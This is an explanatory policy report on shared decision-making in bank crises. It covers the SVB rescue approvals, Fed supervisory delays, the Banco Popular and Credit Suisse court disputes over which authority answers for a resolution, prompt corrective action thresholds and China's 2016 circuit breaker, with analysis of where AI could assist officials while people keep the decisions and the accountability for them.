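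### Why one official could not decide

A 1991 law requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The FDIC may not protect uninsured depositors if this would add to the fund's losses. The law has a "systemic risk exception", which requires three approvals:

1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend it in writing.
2. At least two-thirds of the Fed's Board of Governors do the same.
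3. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, determines that the cheapest resolution would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that using the exception would avoid or reduce the harm.

The Secretary must document the decision and notify Congress within three days. The FDIC must recover any loss by charging banks, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews each use. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) adds that a new law requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

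Congress required so many approvals because, in the 1980s, the FDIC had protected every depositor of Continental Illinois, a large bank, at a cost of $1 billion, and had often done the same at small banks whose failure threatened nobody else. Legislators thought this gave large depositors little reason to care whether their bank was safe. *From FDICIA to Silicon Valley Bank* (Olmem, 2023) explains that Congress kept the exception for emergencies but required several regulators to approve it so that its use would not become routine. In 2008 and 2009, the two boards recommended it five times, and the Treasury Secretary agreed three times.

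The requirement has worked less well than Congress hoped. Olmem points out that uninsured depositors have avoided losses in the large majority of bank failures since 2008. The approvals limit use of the exception, but large depositors can still reasonably expect to get their money back.

In 2023, each authority contributed information that the others lacked. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), FDIC examiners collected new figures from vulnerable banks on their liquid assets, securities and uninsured deposits. Fed staff tracked which banks were borrowing from the discount window, its standing loan facility. Treasury staff asked asset managers and the venture capital industry how losses at SVB would affect the economy. Yellen met the President on Sunday afternoon, which gave the decision an elected leader's backing. The FDIC and Fed boards both voted unanimously.

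The authorities' unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems because they did not reach their views separately. Tetrick told the FDIC's board in a memo that the Fed expected to make a similar recommendation and the Secretary expected to accept it. The FDIC's lawyers also shared their documents beforehand with staff at the Treasury and at two other agencies whose heads sat on the FDIC's board.

If the three bodies share an analysis, they are less likely to block a necessary rescue but more likely to approve an unnecessary one. Suppose, for illustration, that each body wrongly rejects 20% of necessary rescues and wrongly approves 20% of unnecessary ones. If they judge independently, at least one of them blocks a necessary rescue in 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³), and all three approve an unnecessary one in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If they all rely on one analysis, both figures are 20%.

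In 1991, Congress was mainly worried about unnecessary rescues, while officials in March 2023 were mainly worried about failing to act. Giving all three bodies the same AI system would make it easier to act but weaken the check that Congress wanted.

### Sixteen months of findings

The Fed was SVB's main federal supervisor. Its own review, published seven weeks after the failure, shows that staff had found most of the important problems.

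| When | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Weak management of interest-rate risk, in three annual examinations | Gave informal advice, then issued a formal finding in November 2022 |
| November 2021 | Six basic weaknesses in how SVB managed its cash needs | Lowered the liquidity rating from strong to satisfactory in August 2022 |
| May 2022 | An ineffective risk-management programme | Downgraded management in August 2022 |
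| Second half of 2022 | Problems serious enough for an enforcement agreement | Spent more than seven months preparing one, which the bank never received |

The draft agreement cited in the review is dated 10 March 2023, the day SVB closed. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB day to day, had the legal power to change SVB's ratings on its own. In practice, its staff usually treated a ratings change as a joint decision and first sought agreement from staff at the Fed's Board in Washington. They needed the Board staff's approval for an enforcement action against a bank of SVB's size. The Board's staff also oversaw the San Francisco team's work, which gave the team another reason to avoid disagreeing with them.

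The delay had other causes besides consensus. SVB had received a satisfactory rating in July 2021, and staff doubted that it was reasonable to change it so soon. Staff also told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement about the bank's technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve concluded that supervision had been "too deliberative", but found the root cause of the delays hard to establish.

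A second review, by Starling Trust Sciences, a consultancy the Fed hired, is now under way. Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026) reported that the consultancy's first report, in September 2026, reassessed three earlier government reviews. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the initial findings pointed to a culture of risk aversion and diffuse decision-making, not deregulation. The second report, published on 30 November, drew on interviews with current and former Fed officials. It found that the supervisory problems were persistent and not limited to particular officials or policies, according to *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 中财网.

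The Fed's 2023 review put some of the blame on looser rules. Both that review and Starling's are open to suspicion. The Fed was judging itself, and a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned Starling's independence because of its links to Randal Quarles, who led the loosening while at the Fed. But both reviews conclude that staff were slow to act on what they knew, which matters more here than their disagreement about deregulation.

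The most likely reason several authorities could agree in two days, when staff within one organisation could not agree in a year, is that doing nothing would have caused immediate harm. During supervision, inaction left the bank's rating unchanged and caused no immediate trouble, but over the weekend it would have left thousands of businesses without access to most of their money on Monday. This is an inference, because the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review excludes everything after 8 March, and GAO's account of the weekend does not compare it with earlier supervision.

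Better detection by AI would probably have changed little. In June 2022 an internal report already listed SVB among the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a later chapter of the review. In February 2023 a briefing for the Board named SVB as an example of a bank with significant risks. An LLM could have drafted the enforcement agreement in an afternoon, but the agreement would still have needed approval. AI might even have prolonged the delay by giving cautious staff more and more evidence to consider.

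Changing the default would have been more useful. For example, a downgrade proposed by the San Francisco Fed could take effect after 30 days unless the Board's staff objected in writing. The ECB's non-objection procedure works similarly. The Fed would have to accept some mistaken downgrades, but banks can appeal against those, and depositors have no way to challenge a failure to downgrade. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported that the Fed is restructuring its supervision in response to the new review.

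### The rescue as five tasks

OpenAI released GPT-4 two days after the weekend of the rescue, so that weekend provides no direct evidence about today's AI. Only the second column of the table is evidence, while the last three are analysis based on what AI of late 2026 can do.

| Task | Evidence from 2023 | What AI could supply | What it would lack | Who would have to accept the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
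| Estimating losses | Staff expected significant losses for uninsured depositors | A value for each loan and security, with a range | Reliable prices for unusual loans in a panic | The FDIC's board |
| Finding buyers | The FDIC could not sell SVB quickly | A list of possible buyers, draft contracts and a comparison of bids | A buyer willing to take the risk | The buyer's directors and two-thirds of the FDIC's board |
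| Judging contagion | Agencies collected live data on withdrawals at other banks | Constant monitoring and simulations of further runs | Knowledge of how depositors would react to a new announcement | Both boards and the Treasury Secretary |
| Choosing whom to protect | The authorities protected all depositors, but not shareholders or bondholders | The cost of each option and who would lose | A mandate to decide whose losses matter most | Both boards and the Treasury Secretary |
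| Legitimising the cost | The Secretary consulted the President, and the FDIC charged 110 banks | A draft of the official record, with the data behind it | Any standing to spend other people's money | The President, Congress and, in practice, the banks that pay |

AI could probably help most with estimating losses, because the work is largely calculation and the FDIC can later check the result. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion, about 7% of the $231.1 billion in uninsured deposits that the two banks had in 2022. A company with $10 million at SVB would have had $9.75 million uninsured, and a 7% loss on that would have been about $680,000. Its more urgent problem would have been paying staff while it waited for the rest of its money.

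The FDIC can pay uninsured depositors an advance on what it expects to recover. A trustworthy estimate on Saturday might have let it pay them 80% on Monday, or $7.8 million to this company, without using the exception. That would have solved most payroll problems. It might not have stopped runs at other banks, since a 7% loss is still a good reason to move money out of a weak bank. The rescue also calmed markets, and in a panic the losses might have been larger than $16.7 billion.

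AI agents could prepare documents for ten potential buyers of SVB at once and answer their questions overnight. This would help if buyers lacked time to examine the bank, but not if they had examined it and disliked what they saw. The bid that costs the FDIC least may also come from a bank that is already very large. The FDIC's staff recommended that board members see every bid and approve any sale by a two-thirds vote, which would leave that choice to people even if software ranked the bids.

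Current data would help officials judge contagion more than a cleverer model would. Treasury staff relied partly on balance sheets from 31 December. About 90% of Signature's deposits were uninsured on that date, but the figure was 67% when the bank failed, presumably because large depositors had withdrawn their money first. If banks reported withdrawals continuously, either AI or ordinary software could spot such a change within minutes.

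Predicting what depositors will do next is much harder, and nobody can easily check the prediction afterwards. GAO found that withdrawals from all but the largest banks slowed in the week after the rescue and stabilised the following week, but it could not say what would have happened without the rescue. The Congressional Research Service suggests that other banks might have coped with the withdrawals on their own. The Cato Institute doubts that the systemic risk exception stopped the contagion, because First Republic failed seven weeks later. If an AI simulation had predicted 20 more failures without the rescue, nobody could have verified that either.

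The law may nevertheless push officials towards such simulations. At present the Secretary must determine that using the exception "would" avoid or reduce the harm. A House bill from the 2023–24 session of the U.S. Congress would have replaced "would" with "can be shown to" and required the Secretary to document the data and empirical analysis behind the decision. Better records would help GAO, but officials who need proof by Sunday evening may present a simulation as more certain than it is.

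**Choosing whom to protect.** AI could have set out intermediate options, such as protecting only the accounts that companies used for payroll. Comparing these options requires judging how much to help depositors now if that encourages others to be careless later. The law gives that decision to the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve and to the Treasury Secretary.

An AI dissenter, which seemed the best role for AI on a committee, could be useful here. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that the FDIC's guarantee and the Fed's lending programme together protected deposits far more broadly than Congress wanted agencies to without its approval. An AI system could have raised that objection with both boards on Sunday, and members would have had to answer it before voting. They might well have approved the measures anyway, but their reasons would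 be on record.

The 110 banks that paid for the rescue had not caused the failures and had no vote on the decision. The cost still had some legitimacy because the banks could see which officials had approved the rescue, and Congress could question those officials.

### A run without a weekend

Danielsson and Uthemann claimed that distributed decisions are robust, and later warned that human decisions may be too slow for runs driven by AI. The SVB case is some evidence for both claims.

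The process was robust in that several agencies combined confidential information, accepted a common plan and carried it out before markets opened. It is less certain that the plan was the right one, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. This is also only one case, and a week later Swiss authorities had to improvise a rescue of Credit Suisse that led to years of litigation.

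The authorities were too late to save SVB. Customers had withdrawn or requested most of its deposits before the three approvals were under discussion. If $100 billion had left over an eight-hour Friday, withdrawals would have averaged $12.5 billion an hour. The authorities did have time to protect the rest of the banking system, largely because the run peaked just before a weekend.

AI could remove that advantage. If companies let AI agents manage their cash, and payment systems let the agents move it on a Saturday, other banks could fail while two boards are still deciding what to do. The run on SVB shows that people reacting to social media and to one another can empty a bank within two days without AI, but we can't infer from it how much faster AI would make a run.

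AI could shorten the authorities' preparation from two days to a few hours by collecting data, estimating losses and drafting the legal documents. The votes need not take long. Beyond a certain point, the authorities can save more time only by making more decisions in advance, such as agreeing to lend automatically to solvent banks. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the discount window, and it did not have suitable collateral in place when the run began. The Fed's review concluded that fixing these problems would probably not have saved the bank, but could have made its failure more orderly.

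A guarantee for all depositors is harder to automate because the Secretary has to judge the circumstances. The boards could still do part of their work early. The FDIC's draft resolution for First Republic is a useful precedent because it authorised a recommendation only if the bank went into receivership. Each year, the boards could prepare similar conditional resolutions for several types of failure, and AI could keep the figures up to date. In a crisis, members would need to confirm only that the conditions applied, perhaps in a half-hour call, before the Secretary consulted the President. A resolution written months earlier might not satisfy the law if circumstances had changed, so members would need to be able to withdraw it as quickly as they could confirm it.

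The authorities could test this in a crisis exercise. They should use an invented bank rather than SVB, because every current LLM has been trained on accounts of how SVB's crisis ended. The bank's records should have realistic gaps, and the run on its deposits should begin on a Tuesday morning. The authorities should hold the exercise twice with different officials, once with AI and once without. They could then compare how long each approval took and how close each loss estimate came to the figure built into the exercise.

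## Banco Popular and Credit Suisse: who answers in court for a shared decision

When several authorities deal with a failing bank together, the investors who lose money need to know which authority to sue. The EU courts took seven years to settle that question after Spain's Banco Popular failed in 2017. Credit Suisse's bondholders knew from the first day which authority had ordered their losses in 2023, but in late October 2026 they were still waiting for a final ruling on whether the order was lawful.

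### Banco Popular's last days

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that prepares the resolution of the euro area's large banks. In December 2016 it adopted a plan for Banco Popular that relied mainly on bail-in, which means making a bank's investors absorb its losses so that it can keep operating. The plan did not suit the events of early June 2017, when depositors withdrew money so quickly that the Bank of Spain could not lend Banco Popular everything it asked for.

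Ćapeta (2024) set out the sequence of events in *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta delivered on 14 March 2024*, which advised the Court of Justice. On 3 June the SRB told FROB, the Spanish resolution authority, to look for a buyer among five candidates. Two declined, the ECB excluded one, and another dropped out on 6 June. The last, Santander, offered €1 for the whole bank at 3.12 a.m. on 7 June.

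| Body | Its part in the decision | Time limit in law | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Determines whether the bank is failing or likely to fail | Three days, if the SRB says it intends to decide this itself | Found on 6 June that the bank was failing or likely to fail |
| SRB | Decides whether resolution is necessary and drafts the scheme | None | Accepted Santander's offer and sent the scheme to Brussels at 5.13 a.m. |
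| European Commission | Endorses the scheme or objects to its discretionary parts | 24 hours | Endorsed it at 6.30 a.m. |
| Council of the EU (national ministers) | Can object on public-interest grounds if the Commission proposes this within 12 hours | 24 hours | Nothing, because the Commission agreed with the scheme |
| FROB | Runs the sale and carries out the scheme | None | Completed the transfer the same day |

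The scheme cancelled all of Banco Popular's shares and its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count towards a bank's capital because their holders can lose everything while the bank is still operating. It turned a safer class of bonds, Tier 2, into new shares and transferred those to Santander for €1. Depositors lost nothing. The Commission gave its approval three hours and 18 minutes after Santander made its offer.

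The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246 of 7 June 2017 endorsing the resolution scheme* (2017) fills one page. Its only explanation is that the Commission agrees with the scheme, particularly with the SRB's reasons for thinking resolution necessary in the public interest.

### The Commission as defendant

Two foundations that had invested in Banco Popular challenged the SRB's scheme in court. In 2022 the General Court accepted that they could challenge it, but they lost the case. The Commission appealed, arguing in effect that investors had to sue the Commission instead of the SRB. In June 2024 the Court of Justice agreed (case C-551/22 P).

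The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in its digest of that month's rulings that investors can ask the EU courts to annul only an act that changes somebody's legal position, and that the SRB's scheme had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. The Commission could also have changed the scheme's content, because if it objects to the discretionary parts, the SRB has eight hours to rewrite them in line with the Commission's reasons.

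Legislators gave the Commission this role because of the Meroni doctrine, which limits what EU institutions may delegate. In the 1950s Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a scrap-metal levy that the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run. The Court ruled in 1958 that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria. But it may not delegate discretion wide enough for the recipient to make economic policy, because this causes an "actual transfer of responsibility" to a body that the treaties did not empower. The High Authority had kept the right to refuse its approval, but the Court held that this was not enough.

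The Banco Popular ruling shows that the *Meroni* doctrine still applies. Some lawyers had concluded that it no longer did after the Court, in 2014, upheld most of the powers over short selling that legislators had given to an EU agency. Resolving a bank means weighing financial stability against national budgets and the interests of shareholders and creditors, and *Meroni* reserves that kind of choice for the EU institutions. If the SRB's scheme had been binding by itself, the SRB would have been making policy. The Court therefore treated the Commission's endorsement as the act that made the scheme binding, and the Commission has to defend it in court.

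This arrangement gives investors a single act to challenge, and they can still attack the SRB's reasoning, because the Commission adopts it when endorsing a scheme. Aeris Invest, a Luxembourg shareholder, could continue its case because it had challenged both acts. The foundations could not start again, because the deadline for challenging an EU act is about two months and they learned which act to challenge seven years later. Another drawback is that the Commission must defend the decision in court although it did much less of the work than the SRB.

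### Discretion in 77 minutes

The Court relied on the powers the Commission had, not on how long it spent using them. The Commission took 77 minutes, about 5% of the time the law allowed. It may have known the case well by then, because its representative can attend the SRB's meetings and see all the documents. But the Commission's one-page decision doesn't show whether its officials weighed the alternatives or simply trusted the SRB.

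Suppose an AI system had prepared the scheme, including the valuation, the choice of buyer and the draft reasons, and the Commission had endorsed it just as quickly. *Meroni* concerns delegation to other bodies, so it would apply to software only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. An official who can only accept or reject the AI's scheme has no more control than the High Authority kept in the 1950s. To exercise discretion, the official must also be able to change the terms. AI could make this easier because it might redraft a scheme in minutes, while the SRB has eight hours to do so.

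Officials also have to use the power. They can make a real decision in 77 minutes if they have followed the AI's work for three days and asked it to compare a sale with a bail-in. Officials who first open the file at 5.13 a.m. are probably just ratifying the proposal, whether the AI or the SRB wrote it.

The Court held that the technical and discretionary parts of a resolution scheme are "inextricably linked", which makes it hard for people to keep the discretionary choices and leave the calculations to AI. Banco Popular's valuation illustrates why. The accounting firm Deloitte's best estimate was that the bank was worth minus €2 billion, with a range from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion. Shareholders still owned something of value at the top of the range, but nothing at the best estimate. Whoever chooses the assumptions about bad loans therefore partly decides who loses money. An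 AI system that prepared such a valuation should show officials which assumptions change the outcome for each group of investors, so that a person can choose those assumptions deliberately.

This ruling, like *SCHUFA*, meant that somebody had to explain the outcome. The two still appear to conflict, because in *SCHUFA* the Court treated a credit agency's preparatory score as the decision itself. Here the Commission has to defend the SRB's reasons as its own, so nobody needs to sue the SRB. If an authority endorses an AI system's proposal, courts could likewise treat the AI's reasons as the authority's, and the authority would lose if it could not defend them.

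### Credit Suisse and its AT1 bonds

On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse. The Swiss National Bank provided emergency loans. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, supported the rescue with guarantees and emergency legislation. FINMA, the supervisor, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a nominal value of about CHF 16.5 billion. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion.

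FINMA's order relied partly on a power that the Federal Council had given it the same day by adding an article to a recent emergency ordinance. About 3,000 investors appealed. In October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court announced that it had revoked the order in a partial decision on one of the cases (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025).

The court began with the bond contract, which allowed a write-off only after a defined "viability event". It found that no such event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public support provided cash rather than capital. It then considered whether legislation alone could justify the write-off order. It found the Banking Act too vague to justify such a serious interference with property, and the new emergency article unconstitutional, partly because it broke the rules on delegating the power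 to expropriate. The Swiss dispute was therefore similar to *Meroni* in that it concerned whether one authority could give another the power to make such a decision.

FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. FINMA (2025) described the write-down as part of a package to stabilise Credit Suisse through the merger, which needed extraordinary state support. This is a serious policy argument, since UBS might have refused the deal or demanded more public money if the merger had left it with another CHF 16.5 billion of obligations. It is a weaker answer to the bondholders' legal point, because a measure can help a rescue without having a basis in law.

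The Federal Supreme Court has since supported the government in other disputes about the rescue. It upheld the use of emergency powers and limited the state's liability in a ruling analysed in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026). In October 2026 it also found that the Finance Department had lawfully cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top managers, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). That ruling overturned a lower court's decision, which may encourage FINMA. But cancelling a manager's bonus at a bank that needed state aid is easier to justify than cancelling an investor's bond, so the ruling does not settle the AT1 case, which was still pending on 22 October, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

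### Finding the responsible body

On the morning of Banco Popular's sale, the Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that it and FROB "have decided" that the sale was in the public interest. It mentioned that the Commission's endorsement had brought the scheme into force. An investor who read this could reasonably have concluded that the SRB was the body to sue.

The 2024 ruling removed that uncertainty, but some investors may still have no act they can challenge. In another case, Russia's Sberbank challenged both an SRB scheme and the Commission's endorsement of it. In *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both challenges as inadmissible because the scheme was only a preparatory act and the endorsement did not directly concern Sberbank.

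Credit Suisse's bondholders had an easier start because FINMA had issued a formal order in its own name. It is harder to establish who would pay them, because Credit Suisse no longer exists as a separate bank. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether the cancellation of FINMA's order would leave UBS with billions in liabilities. A US appeals court rejected a claim against the Swiss state because Switzerland had acted as a regulator rather than a private participant in the market (Corriere del Ticino, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione*, 2026).

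An AI system that prepared one file for all the authorities would probably make this problem worse. The supervisor could say it had only supplied data, the resolution authority could say it had relied on the system's valuation, and the endorsing institution could say two expert bodies had already accepted the proposal. A complete log could show, for example, that an SRB official changed the treatment of Tier 2 bonds at 4.10 a.m. and that nobody at the Commission opened the valuation. An inquiry could use this to work out who had been careless, but an investor would still not know whom to sue, because that depends on which body has decision authority.

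The authorities could solve much of the problem without AI by stating in every announcement which act is legally binding, who adopted it, where investors can challenge it, and by what deadline. The American rescue law comes closer to this because it requires the Treasury Secretary to document the final determination.

### Obtaining the reasons and valuations

The SRB published its scheme in July 2017 but redacted some of the data on Banco Popular's cash shortage and much of the section on writing down the bank's capital. Aeris Invest filed its case in September 2017. The SRB did not publish its valuations until 2018, and those versions were also incomplete. Aeris therefore had to choose its main arguments before it had seen any valuation of the bank.

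In May 2021 the General Court ordered the SRB to hand over the full scheme and Deloitte's valuation. A month later, after reading the documents, the judges decided they did not need them and removed them from the file. Aeris never saw the full versions and argued on appeal that it could not defend itself properly without them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024). An authority must clearly disclose its reasoning and method, but it may withhold confidential figures, and the Court accepted that investors then cannot dispute those figures. Some secrecy is justified because banks give the SRB sensitive information more readily if they trust it to keep it confidential. But secrecy matters less once a bank has been sold and its problems are public, and an investor who knows the method but not the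 figures can't find an arithmetical error.

More complete records would not have helped Aeris much, because the documents already existed and the obstacle was confidentiality. AI could speed up the public version by marking trade secrets line by line and proposing ranges to replace exact figures, with a draft ready for officials to check within days. Investors might then see most of a valuation before the two-month deadline. Courts could also appoint an expert to rerun the confidential model with different assumptions and report only whether the result changed. If the expert found that shareholders would have kept something had losses on property loans been 5% lower, investors would learn how sensitive the decision was without seeing the individual loans.

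An opaque AI valuation would leave someone challenging the decision in court worse off than Aeris was, because the SRB could not disclose any method. EU law also generally requires the valuer to be independent of the authorities and the bank, so the SRB could not use its own AI for the independent valuation. It could use it for a provisional valuation, which it may carry out itself in an emergency.

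A record of everything the AI did would also leave out much of what the people did. Officials phone one another in a crisis, and some would do so more often if they knew the system kept every message. A person would still need to write a short note at the time explaining why the authorities had rejected the main alternative.

### A remedy years later

Banco Popular's investors could not realistically get their bank back. Santander took it over within hours and asked the Court to preserve the sale even if the investors won. Their best hope was compensation, which EU law grants to investors who lost more in the resolution than they would have in ordinary insolvency. For example, a bondholder who received nothing but would have recovered €10,000 in insolvency should receive €10,000.

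Deloitte delivered this comparison in June 2018, a year after the sale. In March 2020 the SRB decided that nobody was entitled to compensation. Investors challenged the valuer's independence and complained that the SRB had not heard them properly, but the General Court dismissed their cases in November 2023, more than six years after the sale (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023). The SRB never commissioned the definitive valuation that normally follows an urgent provisional one, because it believed this would serve no practical purpose. Ćapeta thought the General Court was right to find that the omission did not make the scheme unlawful.

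Investors who had sued Banco Popular itself before it failed, for instance over how it had sold them its securities, had another route. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-687/23* (2025) confirmed that they can enforce their rights against Santander. Earlier rulings had barred such claims by shareholders who sued after the resolution, so filing a few weeks earlier or later could determine whether an investor had a claim.

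A favourable ruling has not yet given Credit Suisse's bondholders a remedy. The Federal Administrative Court revoked the order but did not decide whether to reverse the write-off. It then put all the other AT1 cases on hold until the Federal Supreme Court rules (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The suspension avoids hundreds of inconsistent judgments, but an investor with a small holding has to wait for somebody else's case.

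Better records could shorten the wait for a remedy, but only partly. If an AI system had saved Banco Popular's loan data, the market prices and each version of the valuation on the night of the sale, a valuer might have completed the insolvency comparison in weeks instead of a year. Investors would still have disputed the assumptions, because nobody can observe an insolvency that never happened. Most of the delay came after the valuation, from the SRB's own procedure and the courts. The authority would also have to keep the software working for a decade, because a saved file is of little use if nobody can run the model that produced it.

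AI could make a late remedy less valuable if it let authorities complete irreversible steps even faster. By the time a judge read the first application, the buyer might have merged the accounts, sold the branches and paid out the proceeds. When authorities know their legal position is uncertain, they can reduce this risk by providing for compensation at the time of the decision.

In the Credit Suisse case, an AI system could have helped most with the law. On 19 March 2023 the main legal question was whether support that supplied cash could count as a viability event under the bond contract. Today's LLMs could compare the bond prospectus with a draft order in minutes and identify the risk that a court would rule that it could not. The Federal Council might well have gone ahead with the write-off anyway, because it had to announce a solution before markets opened on Monday. But it could have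 added a paragraph to the emergency ordinance setting out who would compensate the bondholders if a court later annulled the write-off.

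## Rules that act automatically: bank capital triggers and trading halts

Legislators and regulators took some decisions away from officials long before AI by writing rules that apply when a number crosses a threshold. American banking law has had such a rule since 1991, and China's stock markets had one for four trading days in January 2016. Danielsson and Uthemann's automatic lending facilities would work similarly, so both cases help show how those facilities might fail.

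### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s, American supervisors often let weak banks stay open, hoping they would recover, a practice called forbearance. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings institutions closed or received financial help between 1980 and 1994. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that had struggled to meet capital standards and concluded that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 cases.

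Congress responded that year with "prompt corrective action", under which a bank's capital determines what supervisors must do. The thresholds below come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, as in force in June 2026.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
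| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, and a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | No executive bonuses without permission, and normally an order to raise capital or merge |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Closure within 90 days, with exceptions |

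A bank has to meet every measure, including some that the table leaves out, so one weak ratio moves it down a row. The ban on dividends and the limits on growth apply immediately, without any official acting. Other steps need judgement. A bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the regulator then has about 60 days to decide whether the plan is realistic.

Under the U.S. Code, the regulator can avoid closing a critically undercapitalised bank only if it documents why another course would be better and the FDIC agrees. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank's capital is still critically low after about nine months, the regulator must close it unless the bank passes several tests of its health and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. Officials can therefore still delay, but only by signing their names to written reasons,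 whereas at Silicon Valley Bank they could delay by doing nothing.

### Closed on time, but at a heavy loss

The 2008 crisis was the rule's first serious test, and the rule largely limited forbearance as Congress had intended. The Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve found that regulators closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. One quarter before failure, the median bank reported equity of 1.76% of its assets, compared with minus 1.03% in the crisis of 1980 to 1994. State regulators, who often face local pressure to keep a bank open, valued having a clear threshold.

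The capital rule did not clearly reduce losses. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 270 banks that fell below the capital thresholds and then failed, all of which caused losses to the deposit insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for 25 banks that failed without first crossing a threshold. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the rule seemed to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance. The financial crisis was unusually sudden, and regulators told GAO that the rule was not designed for such a collapse. It may work better when one bank declines slowly in a healthy economy.

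The losses were large because reported capital was often wrong. Outside valuers who examined 190 failed banks put their assets at a median of 36% below book value. A bank that reported $1 billion of assets and $18 million of equity would owe about $340 million more than it had if its assets were really worth 36% less. Banks were slow to recognise bad loans, and examiners often had to make them correct their figures, so an automatic rule still relied on officials to get the capital figures right.

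Capital also falls late in a bank's decline. Examiners gave failing banks one of the two worst ratings a median of 275 days before failure, but the banks became undercapitalised a median of only 107 days before. Of 108 failed banks that the inspectors general reviewed, 20 dropped straight from one of the top two capital categories to the lowest.

Congress had foreseen some of this, so the 1991 law also required numerical standards for banks' asset quality and earnings, which usually deteriorate before capital does. Banks complained about the burden, and in 1994 Congress dropped the requirement. Regulators then issued broad guidelines, but most regulators rarely enforced them.

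GAO tested what earlier triggers could have achieved, using a statistical model with early 2008 data on bad loans, earnings, cash and the concentration of lending. For banks that later failed without crossing a capital threshold, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Such a score is a useful warning and could justify an inspection or a ban on dividends, but not closure, because about four out of five banks with a 20% risk would survive the year.

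The same gap was visible in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature both had strong capital measures the year before they failed, according to GAO's *After 2023 bank failures, here's our roadmap improving bank oversight*. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) asked Congress to consider triggers based on factors such as interest-rate risk and poor management. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

### Four days in China

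A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move by a set amount. China's took effect at the start of 2016, after market turbulence the previous summer. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, it stopped for the rest of the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%. After the pause, its loss reached 7% in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Tuesday the China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the mechanism and said the market needed time to adapt, as Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reported. On Thursday the index fell 5% again. Its loss reached 7% one minute after trading resumed, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the market closed less than half an hour after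 opening. The commission suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman said that the mechanism was not the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effects outweighed the positive ones (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016)).

Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which a threshold attracts prices. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. Investors can't sell during a halt, even though news keeps arriving, so some of them sell when a halt looks likely. Buyers face the same risk, so the price has to fall further to attract them. That brings the market closer to the threshold and gives more investors a reason to sell. Data on American stock futures from 2013 to 2020 are consistent with the model, since volatility and trading both increased as the market approached a threshold.

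Investors in China had another reason to sell heavily. A ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5% of a company was about to expire, and some analysts expected them to sell over 1 trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). The expected sales may explain why prices fell, but they do not easily explain why prices fell so fast after each pause. Sell orders that built up during the pause and fear of the 7% threshold probably contributed to the speed of the fall.

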